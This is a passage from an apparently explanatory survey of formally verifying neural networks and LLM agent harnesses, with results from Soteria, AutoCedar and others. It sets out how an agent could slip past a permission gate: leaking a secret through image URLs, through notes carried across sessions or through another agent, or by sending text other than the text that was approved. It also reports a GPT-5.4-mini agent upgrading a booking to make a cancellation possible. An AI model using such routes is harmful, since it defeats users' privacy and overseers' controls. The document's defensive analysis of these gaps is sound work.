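VGG-16 is slightly larger than GPT-2, but transformers, the type of network used in LLMs, are harder to analyse. Fixing which nodes are active makes a ReLU network linear but not a transformer, because a transformer multiplies pairs of values that both depend on the input and then applies exponentials and division. The vision transformer benchmark uses deliberately small networks and replaces one of the standard operations with a simpler one. An LLM with 100 billion parameters is about 700 times the size of VGG-16 and more than a million times the size of these transformers.

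For the text classifiers, the proof covers only the tiny network that takes a list of 30 numbers as input. It doesn't cover the language model that turned each sentence into those numbers, so this gap remains.

In this table, only the safety certificates concern what a system does over many steps. They resemble the barrier certificates for the spacecraft and cover systems with at most six state variables.

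A verifier's claim that a property holds is also less reliable here than in the hardware competition, because VNN-COMP does not require certificates for proofs. Ladner and colleagues call requiring them a long-term goal. The winner gave one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, while NeuralSAT, which placed fourth, gave 94 such answers.

### Checks on GPT-2

Zhang, Huang and colleagues came closer to checking a whole LLM in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026). They tested GPT-2, which represents each token as a list of 768 numbers. For inputs of eight tokens, they asked whether the most likely next token would stay the same if every number could change by up to ε. Their method certified this for 98% of 50 inputs with ε=0.0005, 92% with 0.001 and 40% with 0.002. Each check took about 22 seconds.

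According to Zhang and colleagues' calibration, these changes, with an ε of 0.001 to 0.002, cover only 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest other token, so the certified region contains no real text except the original eight tokens.

The certificates also fall short of a proof. The method tries 20 random changes to estimate how far GPT-2's final internal values can move, then doubles the estimate as a safety margin. When Zhang and colleagues multiplied by 1.5 instead, the method certified two cases in which an attack then changed the most likely token. They found no such failures after doubling, but the larger margin doesn't guarantee that there are none.

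Ladner and Althoff (2026) write in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* that verifiers do not yet scale to a full LLM, so they ran verification on individual layers of GPT-2 and of four models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. They checked whether a simpler network, which researchers use to interpret a layer, stays close to the original when words in the input are replaced with synonyms.

They propose to verify a whole LLM block by block. A tool would choose a box of possible values for each block's input, compute bounds on the block's output, and show that this output fits inside the next block's box. Zhou and Tripakis used a similar idea when they split their induction check in two. For GPT-2, the boxes are still too small, by a factor of five in one layer. Enlarging a box makes it easier for the previous block's output to fit, but it also enlarges the block's own output, which then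 has to fit into the next box.

A better verifier would not help where the property is false. Ladner and Althoff found that replacing a single word with a synonym changed GPT-2's next token in 21% of cases, so no verifier could prove GPT-2 robust to synonyms in those cases.

### Robustness and safety

Most of these experiments check local robustness, which means that a network's output stays the same when its input changes slightly. A robust LLM can still be unsafe. If it responds to a certain email by sending the secret, it will also send the secret in response to slightly different versions of that email.

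A robustness proof also usually covers one step at a time, and it applies only to inputs close to one particular input. Even in sequence-processing networks much simpler than LLMs, the verifier's approximation errors can grow from step to step. *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement* (Lin and Hong, 2026) reduces these errors by splitting the analysis into cases at the most important time steps, but it also checks only local robustness, on small image and pen-stroke benchmarks.

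### Asking the LLM in every state

One can avoid analysing the weights by running the LLM and recording what it does. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, combine this with model checking. The user supplies a small formal environment, and the tool works as follows:

1. Describe the current state in a prompt and ask the LLM for an action.
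2. Convert its answer into one of the permitted actions, or use a default action if that fails.
3. Add every state that could follow this action.
4. Repeat this for each new state until there are none left.

The result is a transition system with a probability on each step, containing only states that the LLM's choices can lead to. Storm, a probabilistic model checker, then calculates the probability of reaching a forbidden state over runs of any length. Simulation would only estimate this probability from a sample of runs, as *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) points out. That paper applies the same kind of check to policies written by LLMs.

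Gross and colleagues used three tasks, in which a taxi must not run out of fuel, an agent crossing a frozen lake must not fall into the water, and a trader must not go bankrupt. The table gives the probability of failure, with the number of reachable states in brackets. The last row shows policies trained by reinforcement learning.

| Policy | Taxi | Frozen lake | Trader |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 0 (6) | 0.98 (17) | no answer |
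| Llama 3.2 3B | 1 (11) | 0.97 (17) | 0.15 (691) |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 1 (11) | 0.96 (17) | 0 (48) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0 (11) | 0.96 (17) | 0 (94) |
| Mistral 7B | 1 (11) | 0 (4) | 0 (48) |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 (252) | 0.18 (14) | 0 (130) |

All five LLMs were small enough to run on a single ordinary computer, so these failure rates say little about the best current models.

Mistral's perfect score on the frozen lake is misleading. The agent starts in the top left corner of a four-by-four grid. It moves in the direction it chooses only a third of the time and otherwise slips sideways. The only way to visit just four squares with no risk of falling in is to choose "up" every time. This keeps the agent in the top row, so it never reaches its goal at the bottom right.

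DeepSeek's result of zero for the taxi depends partly on the surrounding software, because in two of its six states the LLM's answer did not contain a valid action. The result therefore applies to the LLM together with its prompt and the program that reads its answers. If any of these changes, the tool must build the transition system again.

Running the LLM takes almost all the time. Llama took 11 minutes for 691 states, about a second each. DeepSeek, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, took over four hours for the 17 states of the frozen lake and timed out on the trader after five hours.

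CEGAR and IC3/PDR save work by reasoning about many states at once. This tool can't do that because it has no information about how the LLM will act in a state until it queries the LLM.

### Memory and fixed decoding

"Memoryless" means that the LLM receives only a description of the current state, without its earlier actions or how it reached that state. An LLM agent normally has some record of both.

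The tool could include the history in the state, but the number of states would then grow exponentially with the number of steps. Suppose the mail agent can receive any of ten different messages at each step. After ten steps there are 10 billion possible histories. Asking the LLM for its next action in each, at one second per query, would take more than 300 years, and a real mail agent can receive far more than ten different messages.

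A summary of the history, such as the mail agent's flag t, would be smaller. But a summary is enough only if the LLM acts the same way after every history that shares it. Showing the LLM only the summary would ensure this, but a mail agent needs to see the text of its messages to answer them well.

Gross and colleagues also fixed the random seed so that the same prompt always got the same answer. If the LLM would choose "left" 99% of the time and "right" 1% of the time, a fixed seed will usually record "left", and the tool then never explores what happens after "right". An agent running without a fixed seed would sometimes choose "right". A more accurate model would include both actions with their probabilities, but Ollama, the program that ran the LLMs, did not provide these probabilities at the time.

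### Learning an automaton

Another method learns a small model of a network from the network's answers. *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues, 2020) applies it to recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and update an internal memory after each item. The networks in the paper accept or reject sequences of letters, called words.

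For example, a network might read logs of the mail agent's actions and decide which ones are acceptable. The letters are the four actions, and the property is that the network never accepts a log in which the agent reads the secret and then sends mail without getting approval in between. The method builds a finite automaton, a transition system with finitely many states that also accepts or rejects words:

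1. Ask the network about a number of words, and build an automaton that agrees with its answers.
2. Use model checking to see whether the automaton accepts a forbidden word. If it does, ask the network about that word. If the network accepts it too, report a counterexample. Otherwise, correct the automaton and check it again.
3. If the automaton accepts no forbidden word, test random words to find one that the network accepts and the automaton rejects. If there is one, correct the automaton and return to step 2. If not, report that the property is satisfied.

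This resembles CEGAR, but unlike CEGAR's abstraction, the learned automaton may leave out some of the real system's behaviour. It may reject words that the network accepts, and the random test in step 3 can miss these words.

A reported counterexample is certain because the network has accepted the forbidden word. A "satisfied" result is only statistical. With the settings Khmelnitsky and colleagues used, it gives at least 99.95% confidence that a random word has less than a 0.05% chance of being a violation.

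This guarantee depends on how the tool draws its random words. The tool adds letters one at a time, with a fixed probability of stopping before each one. If words have ten letters on average, only about one in 15,000 is longer than 100 letters. A network that wrongly accepted every forbidden word longer than that could still meet the 0.05% limit.

Khmelnitsky and colleagues compared three methods on 138 test cases, using networks trained to imitate random automata of up to 30 states. Sampling alone found errors in 122 cases, their method in 109, and extracting a full automaton before checking it in 30. Their method took 21 seconds on average and produced counterexamples averaging 11 letters, compared with 92 seconds and 111 letters for sampling alone.

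The automaton can also show that an error is part of a pattern. In one case, the network wrongly accepted the word "abcee", and the automaton had a loop labelled "abce". Repeating the loop up to 100 times always gave another violation. Khmelnitsky and colleagues found such patterns for 81 of the 109 errors.

The same method would be difficult to use on an LLM. Those tests used five letters, and the average automaton had 26 states, which meant learning 130 transitions. With GPT-2's tokens as letters, an automaton of the same size would have about 1.3 million. Using the agent's actions as letters keeps the number small, but then the single letter "browse" stands for every message the agent might find, and the agent's next action may depend on which message it found. The method may also run forever if no finite automaton matches the network.

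### What sampling alone shows

The simplest method is to run the real agent many times and count violations. This needs no formal model of the LLM, and the runs can include whole conversations and the usual random sampling.

Suppose each run has a probability p of leaking the secret. The chance of seeing no leaks in N independent runs is (1 − p)ᴺ. To find the largest p that is still plausible, set this chance to 5%:

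(1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If the true leak rate were above this bound, the chance of seeing no leaks would be less than 5%. So after 10,000 clean runs, we can be 95% confident that the leak rate is at most about 0.03%.

At that rate, a service that handles a million similar sessions a day could still have up to 300 leaks a day. Showing that the rate is below one in a billion would take about 3 billion runs without a leak.

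Every test is another chance to miss an error, so repeated testing requires larger samples. By Khmelnitsky and colleagues' formula, the first random test in their method needs about 16,600 words, and each later test needs about 1,400 more than the one before.

The bound applies only to runs like those in the sample. For example, 10,000 clean sessions of 500 actions each would provide no evidence about the bug at n=999, which only a longer session can reach.

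An attacker causes the same problem by choosing inputs that ordinary users would almost never send. If one particular email always makes the agent leak the secret, an attacker who knows that email succeeds every time, even though the leak rate on ordinary mail may be one in a trillion. Testing with known attacks helps, but the resulting bound covers only attacks drawn from the same distribution as the tested ones.

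The inductive proof for the mail agent with a working gate has no such limit, because it covers every run of the transition system, no matter how unlikely the run is or what the LLM or an attacker chooses.

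## What can be proved about the software around an LLM agent?

The proof about the mail agent holds for any LLM because it concerns the harness, the ordinary software between the model and the outside world. An LLM only produces text. The harness reads that text, checks whether it contains a tool call, runs the call if the rules allow it, and returns the result to the model. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) divides a harness into eight components, including the tools, the memory that lasts from one model call to the next, and a permission model that determines which actions run automatically, which need approval and which never run.

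### The LLM as an unrestricted component

One step of an LLM agent has two parts. The LLM produces an output u from the conversation so far, h, and the harness uses u to move from state s to state s′:

LLM(h, u) ∧ Harness(s, u, s′)

The first part is the one that nobody can analyse for a large model. A verifier can simply delete it, which leaves

Harness(s, u, s′)

with no restriction on u. Deleting a condition can only add solutions, so the simplified system is an abstraction of the real agent. A proof about it therefore holds even if the LLM is deliberately trying to leak the secret.

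The check stays small even when the LLM may output any text, because the harness sorts all possible texts into a few cases. In the mail agent, an output is either a valid call to one of the four tools or any other text, which changes nothing. The solver therefore chooses between five cases, and the formula contains no neural network.

*Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) applies the same idea to skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that extend an agent. It treats the LLM as an adversary that may do anything, and the proof covers only the scripts and the code that launches them. The paper also recommends testing the running system with attacks, since these can exercise the parts the proof leaves out.

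This abstraction can cause false alarms, for example when the LLM always asks for approval even though no gate forces it to. CEGAR would normally check whether a counterexample is spurious, but here that would require analysing the LLM. It is more practical to treat the counterexample as a design fault and change the harness to make that run impossible.

The argument also depends on every effect of the agent passing through a tool that the formal model includes. Suppose the harness shows the agent's notes in a window that loads images from the web. The agent can put the secret in an image's address, and the request for that image leaks the secret without any call to the send tool. A tool that runs arbitrary commands is worse, because the agent might use it to find the mail password or edit the harness.

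Keeping the trusted part small can reduce this risk. A separate program could hold the secret file, the mail password and the flags, and be the only route to the file and the mail server. The proof could then treat the rest of the harness as unrestricted, like the LLM, and would concern only this small program. The operating system and network settings would still have to block any other route.

### A faulty tool

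Suppose a developer gives the mail agent a fifth tool, which summarises a file:

| Action | Permitted when | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise file | always | t=1 |

A summary of the secret document contains secret information, so the tool correctly sets t=1. But the developer forgot to close the gate, and bounded model checking finds a leak at k=2:

| After | t | a | f | l |
|---|---|---|---|---|
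| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Summarise file | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Send mail | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

CEGAR finds the same run and confirms that the real system can follow it. IC3/PDR works backwards from l=1 to the states with t=1, a=0 and f=0. In the original system, no single action led from the start to these states, but summarising now does, so the chain of proof obligations reaches an initial state.

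The old invariant also exposes the mistake:

F: l=0, and if t=1 and a=0 then f=1.

The initial state satisfies F, but summarising from there leads to a state that doesn't.

The developer repairs the tool by giving it the same effect as reading the secret, which sets t=1, f=1 and a=0. F is then an inductive invariant again. The checks for the four old tools haven't changed, so only the summary tool needs a new one. It passes because the tool closes the gate, as F requires, and doesn't change l.

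A different repair would pass the check but still be wrong. The developer could leave the summary tool unchanged and make the send tool refuse whenever t=1 and a=0. No run would then reach l=1, but the agent could get approval first, then summarise the secret and send it, because the faulty summary tool leaves a=1. The harness would accept an approval that the person gave before the agent had seen the secret. Closing the gate and resetting a in the summary tool prevents this.

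### What carries over from hardware and software

Permissions and simple data-flow rules are the easiest parts of an agent to verify, because a few flags usually describe them. For example, the flag t records that secret information has entered the LLM's context. Once t is set, the harness treats anything the LLM writes as possibly containing that information.

The proof can stay simple as the number of files grows. Suppose an agent has access to 100 confidential files, each with its own t, a and f, and can send mail only when all 100 gates are open. These 300 flags have 2³⁰⁰ combinations, but the invariant is just l=0 and the same short clause repeated for each file. IC3/PDR can find clauses like these separately.

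Tool contracts carry over too. The proof requires the summary tool only to close the gate, cancel any approval and send nothing, however it writes its summaries. A developer can replace the tool without changing the proof, as long as the new one meets this contract. Someone still has to verify or test that it does.

The invariant can also serve as a certificate, as it does for hardware. The developer stores F with the harness and reruns the checks whenever someone adds or changes a tool, but does not need a new proof when replacing the LLM.

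### Where an agent is harder than a circuit

Because the gate doesn't interpret free text, it also blocks harmless messages such as "Lunch at noon?". An agent that reads many confidential documents may need approval for almost everything it writes.

**Tools with unknown effects.** A sound contract for a tool that can run any command must assume that the tool may do anything the operating system allows, which is too weak to prove much. Tools from other companies raise a similar problem. Many agents connect to them through a standard interface, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) point out that MCP offers only minimal, optional descriptions of what a tool does and advises treating tools as untrusted. They propose requiring labels for a tool's capabilities, the confidentiality of its data and how far to trust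 its output. Because labels from an unknown vendor may be wrong, they suggest limiting agents to trusted vendors or requiring someone to certify the labels.

**Shared memory.** Suppose the mail agent can save notes, and t, a and f reset to 0 at the start of each session. The agent reads the secret, copies it into a note and ends the session. In the next session, it opens the note and sends the contents. The gate is open because t=0, and even l stays at 0, so a checker would miss the leak.

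The harness needs another flag, m, for "the notes may contain the secret". Saving a note while t=1 sets m=1, and opening the notes while m=1 has the same effect as reading the secret. A single note saved while t=1 can therefore make the harness treat all the notes as confidential. Drafts, calendar entries and shared databases need the same treatment.

**Several agents.** Two agents may each satisfy F and still leak the secret together. The first reads it and passes it to the second in an internal message, and the second, whose t is still 0, sends it out. To prevent this, the message has to carry the first agent's flag. Three agents with four flags each have only 16³ = 4,096 combinations, which are easy to check. But some agents create others, so the number of agents may have no fixed limit, and the invariant then has to cover any number of them.

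### Choosing the forbidden states

Doshi and colleagues also address an earlier step, identifying what an agent must not do. They use System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a safety method from fields such as aviation that looks for hazards in the interactions between parts of a system.

Their example is an agent that resolves calendar conflicts and can list events, update an event and send an email. When a user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease that clashes with a work meeting, the agent moves the meeting and reveals the reason in its email to colleagues. This happens even though each tool works correctly and there is no attacker.

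The analysis begins with the people the agent affects and what each of them values. The user values privacy, so the corresponding loss is a leak of private information. The other attendees value timely updates. The developers then look for behaviour that could cause each loss and turn the important cases into precise rules:

1. The details of an event are private to anyone who isn't attending it, and information derived from private data is at least as private. An email must not contain data that is private to its recipient.
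2. After every update to an event, the agent must immediately send one email to each attendee.

The harness can enforce these rules by blocking an action, requiring it, allowing it without asking, or asking the user. Blocking all email once the agent has listed the calendar's events would be cautious, but it would conflict with the second rule, because the agent needs to see the events before it can resolve a clash between them. Doshi and colleagues suggest hiding unrelated events from the LLM before it writes the email, or allowing emails that use an approved template.

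The tools, messages and labels were modelled in Alloy, a modelling language with a tool that searches all runs up to a chosen size. Without the rules, Alloy quickly found a run that put private data in an external email. With the rules, it found no such run but still found useful ones, such as one where the agent moves an event and emails the participants.

The bounded search doesn't cover longer runs, and it assumes that the labels are correct. Doshi and colleagues had not yet built the program that would enforce the rules on a real agent. Still, an inductive proof may be feasible because the first rule depends mainly on labels and the order of tool calls.

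### Plans that a verifier checks first

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) verifies an agent's plan before the agent runs any tools. The system has the LLM write the plan as a guarded transition system. Each state is a stage of the work, and each transition makes at most one tool call. Guards, which are conditions on the data collected so far, determine which transition the agent may take.

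One of their plans handles a request to cancel a flight reservation:

1. Look up the reservation.
2. Calculate how many hours ago the customer booked it.
3. Cancel if the answer is 24 or less, and otherwise refuse.

The plan is wrong because the airline's policy also requires the agent to check that the customer hasn't already flown part of the trip.

To find such mistakes, Soteria works through the plan and computes a formula Σ(s) for each stage s. Σ(s) describes what must be true when the agent gets there, given the guards it has passed and the contracts of the tools it has called. Soteria then generates three kinds of conditions:

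- **Contracts.** If a tool has precondition P and its call has guard g, then Σ(s) ∧ g must imply P.
- **Progress.** Σ(s) must be possible, and it must imply g₁ ∨ … ∨ gₙ, where these are the guards on the ways out of s and ∨ means "or". Otherwise the plan has a useless stage or can get stuck.
- **Policy.** Every path to the end of the plan must obey every rule.

For the policy conditions, Soteria keeps a log of the calls on each path, with their order, inputs and results. It also tracks which tool results each variable came from, so a rule can require that a refund use the amount from the original reservation.

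For every cancellation in the log, there must be an earlier check on the same reservation showing that no flight has been flown. The faulty plan has a cancellation but no such check. Soteria passes the conditions to Dafny, a program verifier that uses an SMT solver, and Dafny reports which condition fails. The LLM then receives the error and tries to repair the plan, up to eight times.

In the same form, the mail agent's rule would be

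for every send c and every read r ≺ c, there is an approval p with r ≺ p ≺ c

where ≺ means "happens before" and a summary counts as a read. The harness proof had to compress this history into flags because the agent's runs can be of any length. Soteria can keep the whole log because it rejects plans with loops, so every path has a known maximum length. For the same reason, it doesn't have to search for an inductive invariant.

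Common procedures, such as cancelling a booking or paying a refund, become sub-plans with their own contracts. The main plan can then use them like tools. In one test, this reduced the median plan length from 11 stages to 8. Soteria verified 65 of 68 plans with sub-plans, compared with 38 of 60 without them.

Verifying a plan doesn't guarantee that the LLM will follow it. By default, Soteria shows the LLM the remaining steps as a guide, but the LLM can choose any tool. A monitor therefore checks each proposed call in light of the calls made so far, and blocks it if it would break a rule. The LLM can then use the plan to find another way forward. If a tool returns something that its contract excludes, the monitor stops the run. Soteria also has a strict mode, in which the agent can make only the calls that the plan allows at that point.

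### How well did Soteria work?

He and colleagues tested Soteria on 207 tasks with four LLMs. The tasks involved airline reservations, retail orders, and work with files and documents from a benchmark called Toolathlon. A task counted as a success only if the agent completed it without breaking any rule. The table shows Soteria's success rate, with the best rate among four alternatives in brackets. The alternatives were the LLM without a guardrail, a second LLM that judged each action, and two monitors that enforced written rules.

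| Model | Airline (50 tasks) | Retail (114 tasks) | Toolathlon (43 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 60% (50%) | 35.1% (20.2%) | 11.6% (2.3%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% (36%) | 45.6% (38.6%) | 16.3% (2.3%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70% (30%) | 56.1% (31.6%) | 9.3% (4.7%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88% (56%) | 90.4% (46.5%) | 18.6% (11.6%) |

On average, Soteria's success rate was 1.7 times that of the best alternative. It also obeyed every rule on every task, while no alternative did so on more than 93% of the tasks in any benchmark.

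The monitor enforced the same rules that He and colleagues used for scoring, which makes the perfect score less surprising. When they added Soteria's components one at a time on the airline tasks, verified plans with sub-plans still left 12 violations with GPT-5.4-mini and 22 with Gemini. Adding the monitor reduced both to zero and raised success from 50% to 60% with GPT-5.4-mini and from 38% to 62% with Gemini. They didn't test this monitor without a plan, so the experiment doesn't show how much the final success rate depends on having one.

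Soteria's lead over other methods can also be small. He et al. repeated the GPT-5.4-mini airline test five times, allowing only three attempts to repair a plan. Soteria averaged 50.8% and AgentSpec, one of the rule-based monitors, averaged 48.0%, with overlapping uncertainty ranges.

On Toolathlon, obeying the rules sometimes meant completing fewer tasks. Opus without a guardrail completed 30.2% of them, ignoring violations, and Soteria completed 18.6%. Soteria was cheaper there, at $0.43 per task against $0.97. On the airline tasks it cost more, at $0.80 against $0.32, because it wrote a new plan each time the customer replied.

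An LLM drafted the rules and tool contracts, but He and colleagues still had to compare them with the written policies clause by clause. This took a few hours per benchmark and resulted in 24 rules for the airline, 33 for the shop and 41 for Toolathlon. They corrected some rules and added missing ones while auditing the results, so the 100% figure applies to the corrected set.

One failure of an unguarded agent shows how hard it is to write such rules. A customer wanted to cancel two reservations. GPT-5.4-mini upgraded one of them to business class, which made it eligible for cancellation, and then cancelled both. The benchmark gave the agent full credit. He and colleagues call the upgrade an unintended workaround. Soteria's monitor would have blocked these cancellations because the agent hadn't checked whether the customer had already flown. But neither of the two cancellation rules forbids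 the workaround, so an agent could still upgrade the reservation, look it up again, check the flights and then cancel.

### Protocols and workflows

Other projects apply formal methods to the structure of an agent system, but what they establish varies a lot.

*Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems* (Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik, 2025) describes two transition systems. The first models a host agent that divides a request into sub-tasks and gives them to tools or other agents. The second follows a single sub-task through 11 states, such as "ready", "in progress" and "failed".

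They then state 30 properties in temporal logic, a notation for claims about how runs unfold. Ten of these are safety properties, including:

- The host calls a tool or another agent only after a validation module has approved it.
- A sub-task starts only when every sub-task it depends on has finished.
- A sub-task can become "completed" only from "in progress".

Allegrini and colleagues assume that the validation module works correctly. They don't report running a model checker, and they leave extracting the models from real code to future work. The paper therefore gives developers properties they could check, but doesn't show that any existing harness has them. Checking them should often be feasible, since ten sub-tasks with 11 states each have about 26 billion combinations, which is small by the standards of hardware verification.

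The list also misses one of the attacks the paper describes, in which an agent without access to a sensitive tool asks a second agent, which has access, to use it. None of the 30 properties specifies which agent may use which tool, so if both agents have passed validation, this attack can satisfy all of them.

#### Assuming that the LLM does its job

*Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) verifies workflows, which are written instructions that divide an agent's task into steps. It uses Lean 4, a language for computer-checked mathematical proofs. The first check finds structural errors, such as a step that uses a variable no earlier step has set. The second gives each step a precondition and a postcondition, and proves that each precondition holds when the workflow reaches that step.

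This proof assumes that whenever an LLM starts a step with the precondition satisfied, it can produce a result that satisfies the postcondition. The mail agent's proof makes almost the opposite assumption. If a workflow's first step is "get approval" and its second is "send the secret", Lean can prove that approval comes first only by assuming that the LLM gets it, so the proof doesn't cover an LLM that skips the first step.

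A further check looks for such failures after a run. It uses Lean and ordinary programs where possible, and another LLM to judge conditions written in plain language.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on 50 difficult software problems and 100 questions about AI papers, with five LLMs. Workflows that passed verification did better than those that failed by 14.80% on the software problems and 9.07% on the questions, an average of 11.94%. Revising workflows based on the results of the checks improved performance on the software problems by a further 7.47%. The method therefore seems useful for finding badly written instructions, but it doesn't protect against a model that doesn't follow good ones.

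#### AgentVerify

Fang's *AgentVerify* applies model checking to an agent's control flow, including how the agent manages memory, calls tools and interacts with people. According to Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, AgentVerify uses a finite-state machine in which the LLM may give any answer, and verifies each kind of rule separately.

This is close to the method used on the mail agent, but the evidence that it works in practice is weak. In their survey, Dantas and colleagues rated AgentVerify as having a high risk of bias. They gave this rating to studies with problems such as a thin evaluation in a single field or claims of effectiveness without figures.

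### Scaling to long tasks

Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies of specification, verification and enforcement for LLM agents. Only four used model checking on agent plans or workflows. None of the 38 showed model checking at the scale of realistic long tasks, such as software repairs that may take hundreds of actions. Existing verified systems handled 5 to 30 actions.

*Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues, 2025), one of the four studies, used LLMs to translate written plans into transition systems and temporal-logic formulas, then ran a model checker on them. On a simplified set of planning problems, GPT-5 scored 96.3% on F1, a measure that accounts for both missed errors and false alarms. However, the model checker can't check whether the translation is faithful to the plan. Soteria is too recent for the survey's main search in May 2026,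 but its median plan has eight stages, also within the range of 5 to 30.

Long tasks are a problem mainly for methods that check a particular plan, because each extra action adds to what they have to analyse. The mail agent's inductive proof avoids this problem and allows the LLM to choose its next action as it goes. This kind of proof depends on how many flags the rule needs and how accurately the model describes each tool. No project in this section has shown such a proof for the complete harness of a widely used agent.

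None of the projects described in detail here relies on CEGAR or IC3/PDR for its results. Soteria uses Dafny, Doshi and colleagues use Alloy, and Wang and colleagues use Lean. More advanced search would make little difference for a plan with eight stages or a gate with four flags.

CEGAR and IC3/PDR could be more useful for checking the harness's code. The mail agent's proof covers a table of actions, and a programming error could make the real gate behave differently from that table. Microsoft's SLAM used CEGAR to check similar rules about the order of calls in device drivers. But SLAM worked on C programs, while many harnesses are written in Python or TypeScript and depend on databases and online services that are hard to model. A small separate gate, written in a language with a good verifier, would be a more realistic target than the whole harness.

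## How reliable are the written property and the model of the world?

A verified gate can still let the secret out. Suppose the mail agent reads the secret, asks a person to approve the message "Lunch at noon?", and then sends the secret instead. The written property forbids sending without approval, and the model sets a=1 on approval without recording which message was approved. The send therefore leaves l at 0, and the proof still holds.

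The developer can fix this by having the gate store the approved text and send only that text. But verification would not have led the developer to this fix, because a proof assumes that the property and the model of the world are correct, and either can be wrong.

### Conditions that a program can check

A program can read the recipient and amount of a payment directly from a tool call, and it can record the order of calls in flags. It can't directly check whether a message is deceptive, but a developer could ask a second LLM to judge each message. A verifier could then prove that the harness never sends a message the judge has labelled deceptive, but the proof would hold even if the labels were wrong.

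*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 80 benchmarks for the safety and security of tool-using agents and found that 61% had no written requirements for the agent's behaviour. Another 24% had only general goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe", without defining the word. The rest had rules precise enough to check, such as the airline's rule about trips the customer has already begun.

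Hong and colleagues then examined the requirements in three benchmarks that do have precise rules. Ordinary software checks could enforce 74% of the requirements, and 95% of those enforceable requirements needed only simple checks, mostly on the inputs to a tool. The 74% figure probably doesn't apply to general-purpose agents. Hong and colleagues report that all the benchmarks with checkable requirements were for agents with a specialised job, where a company can list most of the rules in advance.

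A developer can sometimes replace a vague rule with a precise one. *interwhen* (2026) gives "respond as soon as possible" as an example of a rule that is hard to check. "Respond within ten minutes" is easy to check, but an agent can obey it by always waiting nine minutes, even when it could respond sooner.

### Translating rules into logic

Writing formal rules takes expertise, so many projects have an LLM translate them from ordinary language. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) call this translation autoformalization in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*.

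Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark from *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of LLM translations had the right meaning. The LLM is given a description of a planning problem, such as turning stacks of blocks upside down, and has to write the starting situation and the goal in PDDL, a formal language for planning. An algorithm then decides whether the result describes the same problem as a correct version, even if the two look different.

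GPT-4o's translations were valid PDDL in 96.1% of cases, and 94.4% described a solvable problem, but only 24.8% described the right one. In about 70% of cases, a planner could therefore have found a valid plan for the wrong problem. The highest share of translations describing the right problem was 34.2%, from Gemma 2 27B after extra training on the task.

These figures are a poor guide to current LLMs. The models tested are more than two years old, and many of their errors came from adding object types that the given problem did not use. Accuracy rose sharply when Zuo and colleagues ignored this mistake. The test also covers only three toy settings, and none of its problems is a safety rule.

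Newer results are better for access rules, which determine who may do what in software. *AUTOCEDAR* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6-Luna on 200 written requirements, with and without the paper's tool. It also cites a 2025 study in which LLMs had to reconstruct existing policies.

| Task | System | Right meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Planning problems (2024) | GPT-4o | 24.8% |
| Planning problems (2024) | Gemma 2 27B, extra training | 34.2% |
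| Reconstructing access policies (2025) | Models without reasoning | 45.8% |
| Reconstructing access policies (2025) | Reasoning models | 93.7% |
| Access policies from written requirements (2026) | GPT-6-Luna alone | 66.0% |
| Access policies from written requirements (2026) | GPT-6-Luna with AutoCedar | 89.0% |

The tasks differ too much for the table to measure progress, but the improvement from reasoning is large. Even at 93.7%, about one policy in 16 is wrong, and a wrong policy can look as convincing as a correct one.

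Adding a proof doesn't necessarily catch a mistake in the specification. In *interwhen*, an LLM first turns a written policy into a formal specification. It then writes a program that checks the agent, together with a Lean proof that this program matches the specification. The proof covers only the second step, so if the LLM misreads the policy in the first, the program will check the agent against the wrong specification.

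### AutoCedar and its target

AutoCedar adds a target between the written requirements and the finished policy. It writes policies in Cedar, a language for access rules. In the paper's example, a musician shares an album through a web app. Band members and the producer may download tracks, but nobody may download a track under embargo. AutoCedar works as follows:

1. An LLM translates each requirement into a small condition in Cedar. A reviewer sees the condition in plain English next to the original sentence, and approves or rejects it.
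2. The tool combines the approved conditions into a floor L, the requests that the policy must allow, and a ceiling U, the most that it may allow.
3. The LLM writes a complete policy, and a solver checks whether the set P of requests it allows satisfies L ⊆ P ⊆ U.
4. If the check fails, the LLM receives a counterexample where there is one and tries again. It cannot change the target.

Vatsa and colleagues deleted the embargo rule from a finished policy to show a failed check. The solver returned a request that the policy allows but the ceiling does not, in which the producer downloads an embargoed track.

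Vatsa and colleagues had a correct policy for each of the 200 requirements. AutoCedar finished policies for 197 of them, and 178 of these allowed exactly the same requests as the correct policy. The other 19 passed their own targets because the targets were wrong. In 17 of the 19, the target required the policy to allow a request that the correct policy refuses.

The result therefore depends on who checks the target. Suppose the tool records "band member" as a role that any user can have. A member of any band could then download the album, and no later check would detect the error, because every check uses the same vocabulary. The reviewer can be a person or another LLM. An LLM reviewer may misread a sentence in the same way as the LLM that translated it, and Vatsa and colleagues have not yet evaluated the tool with human reviewers.

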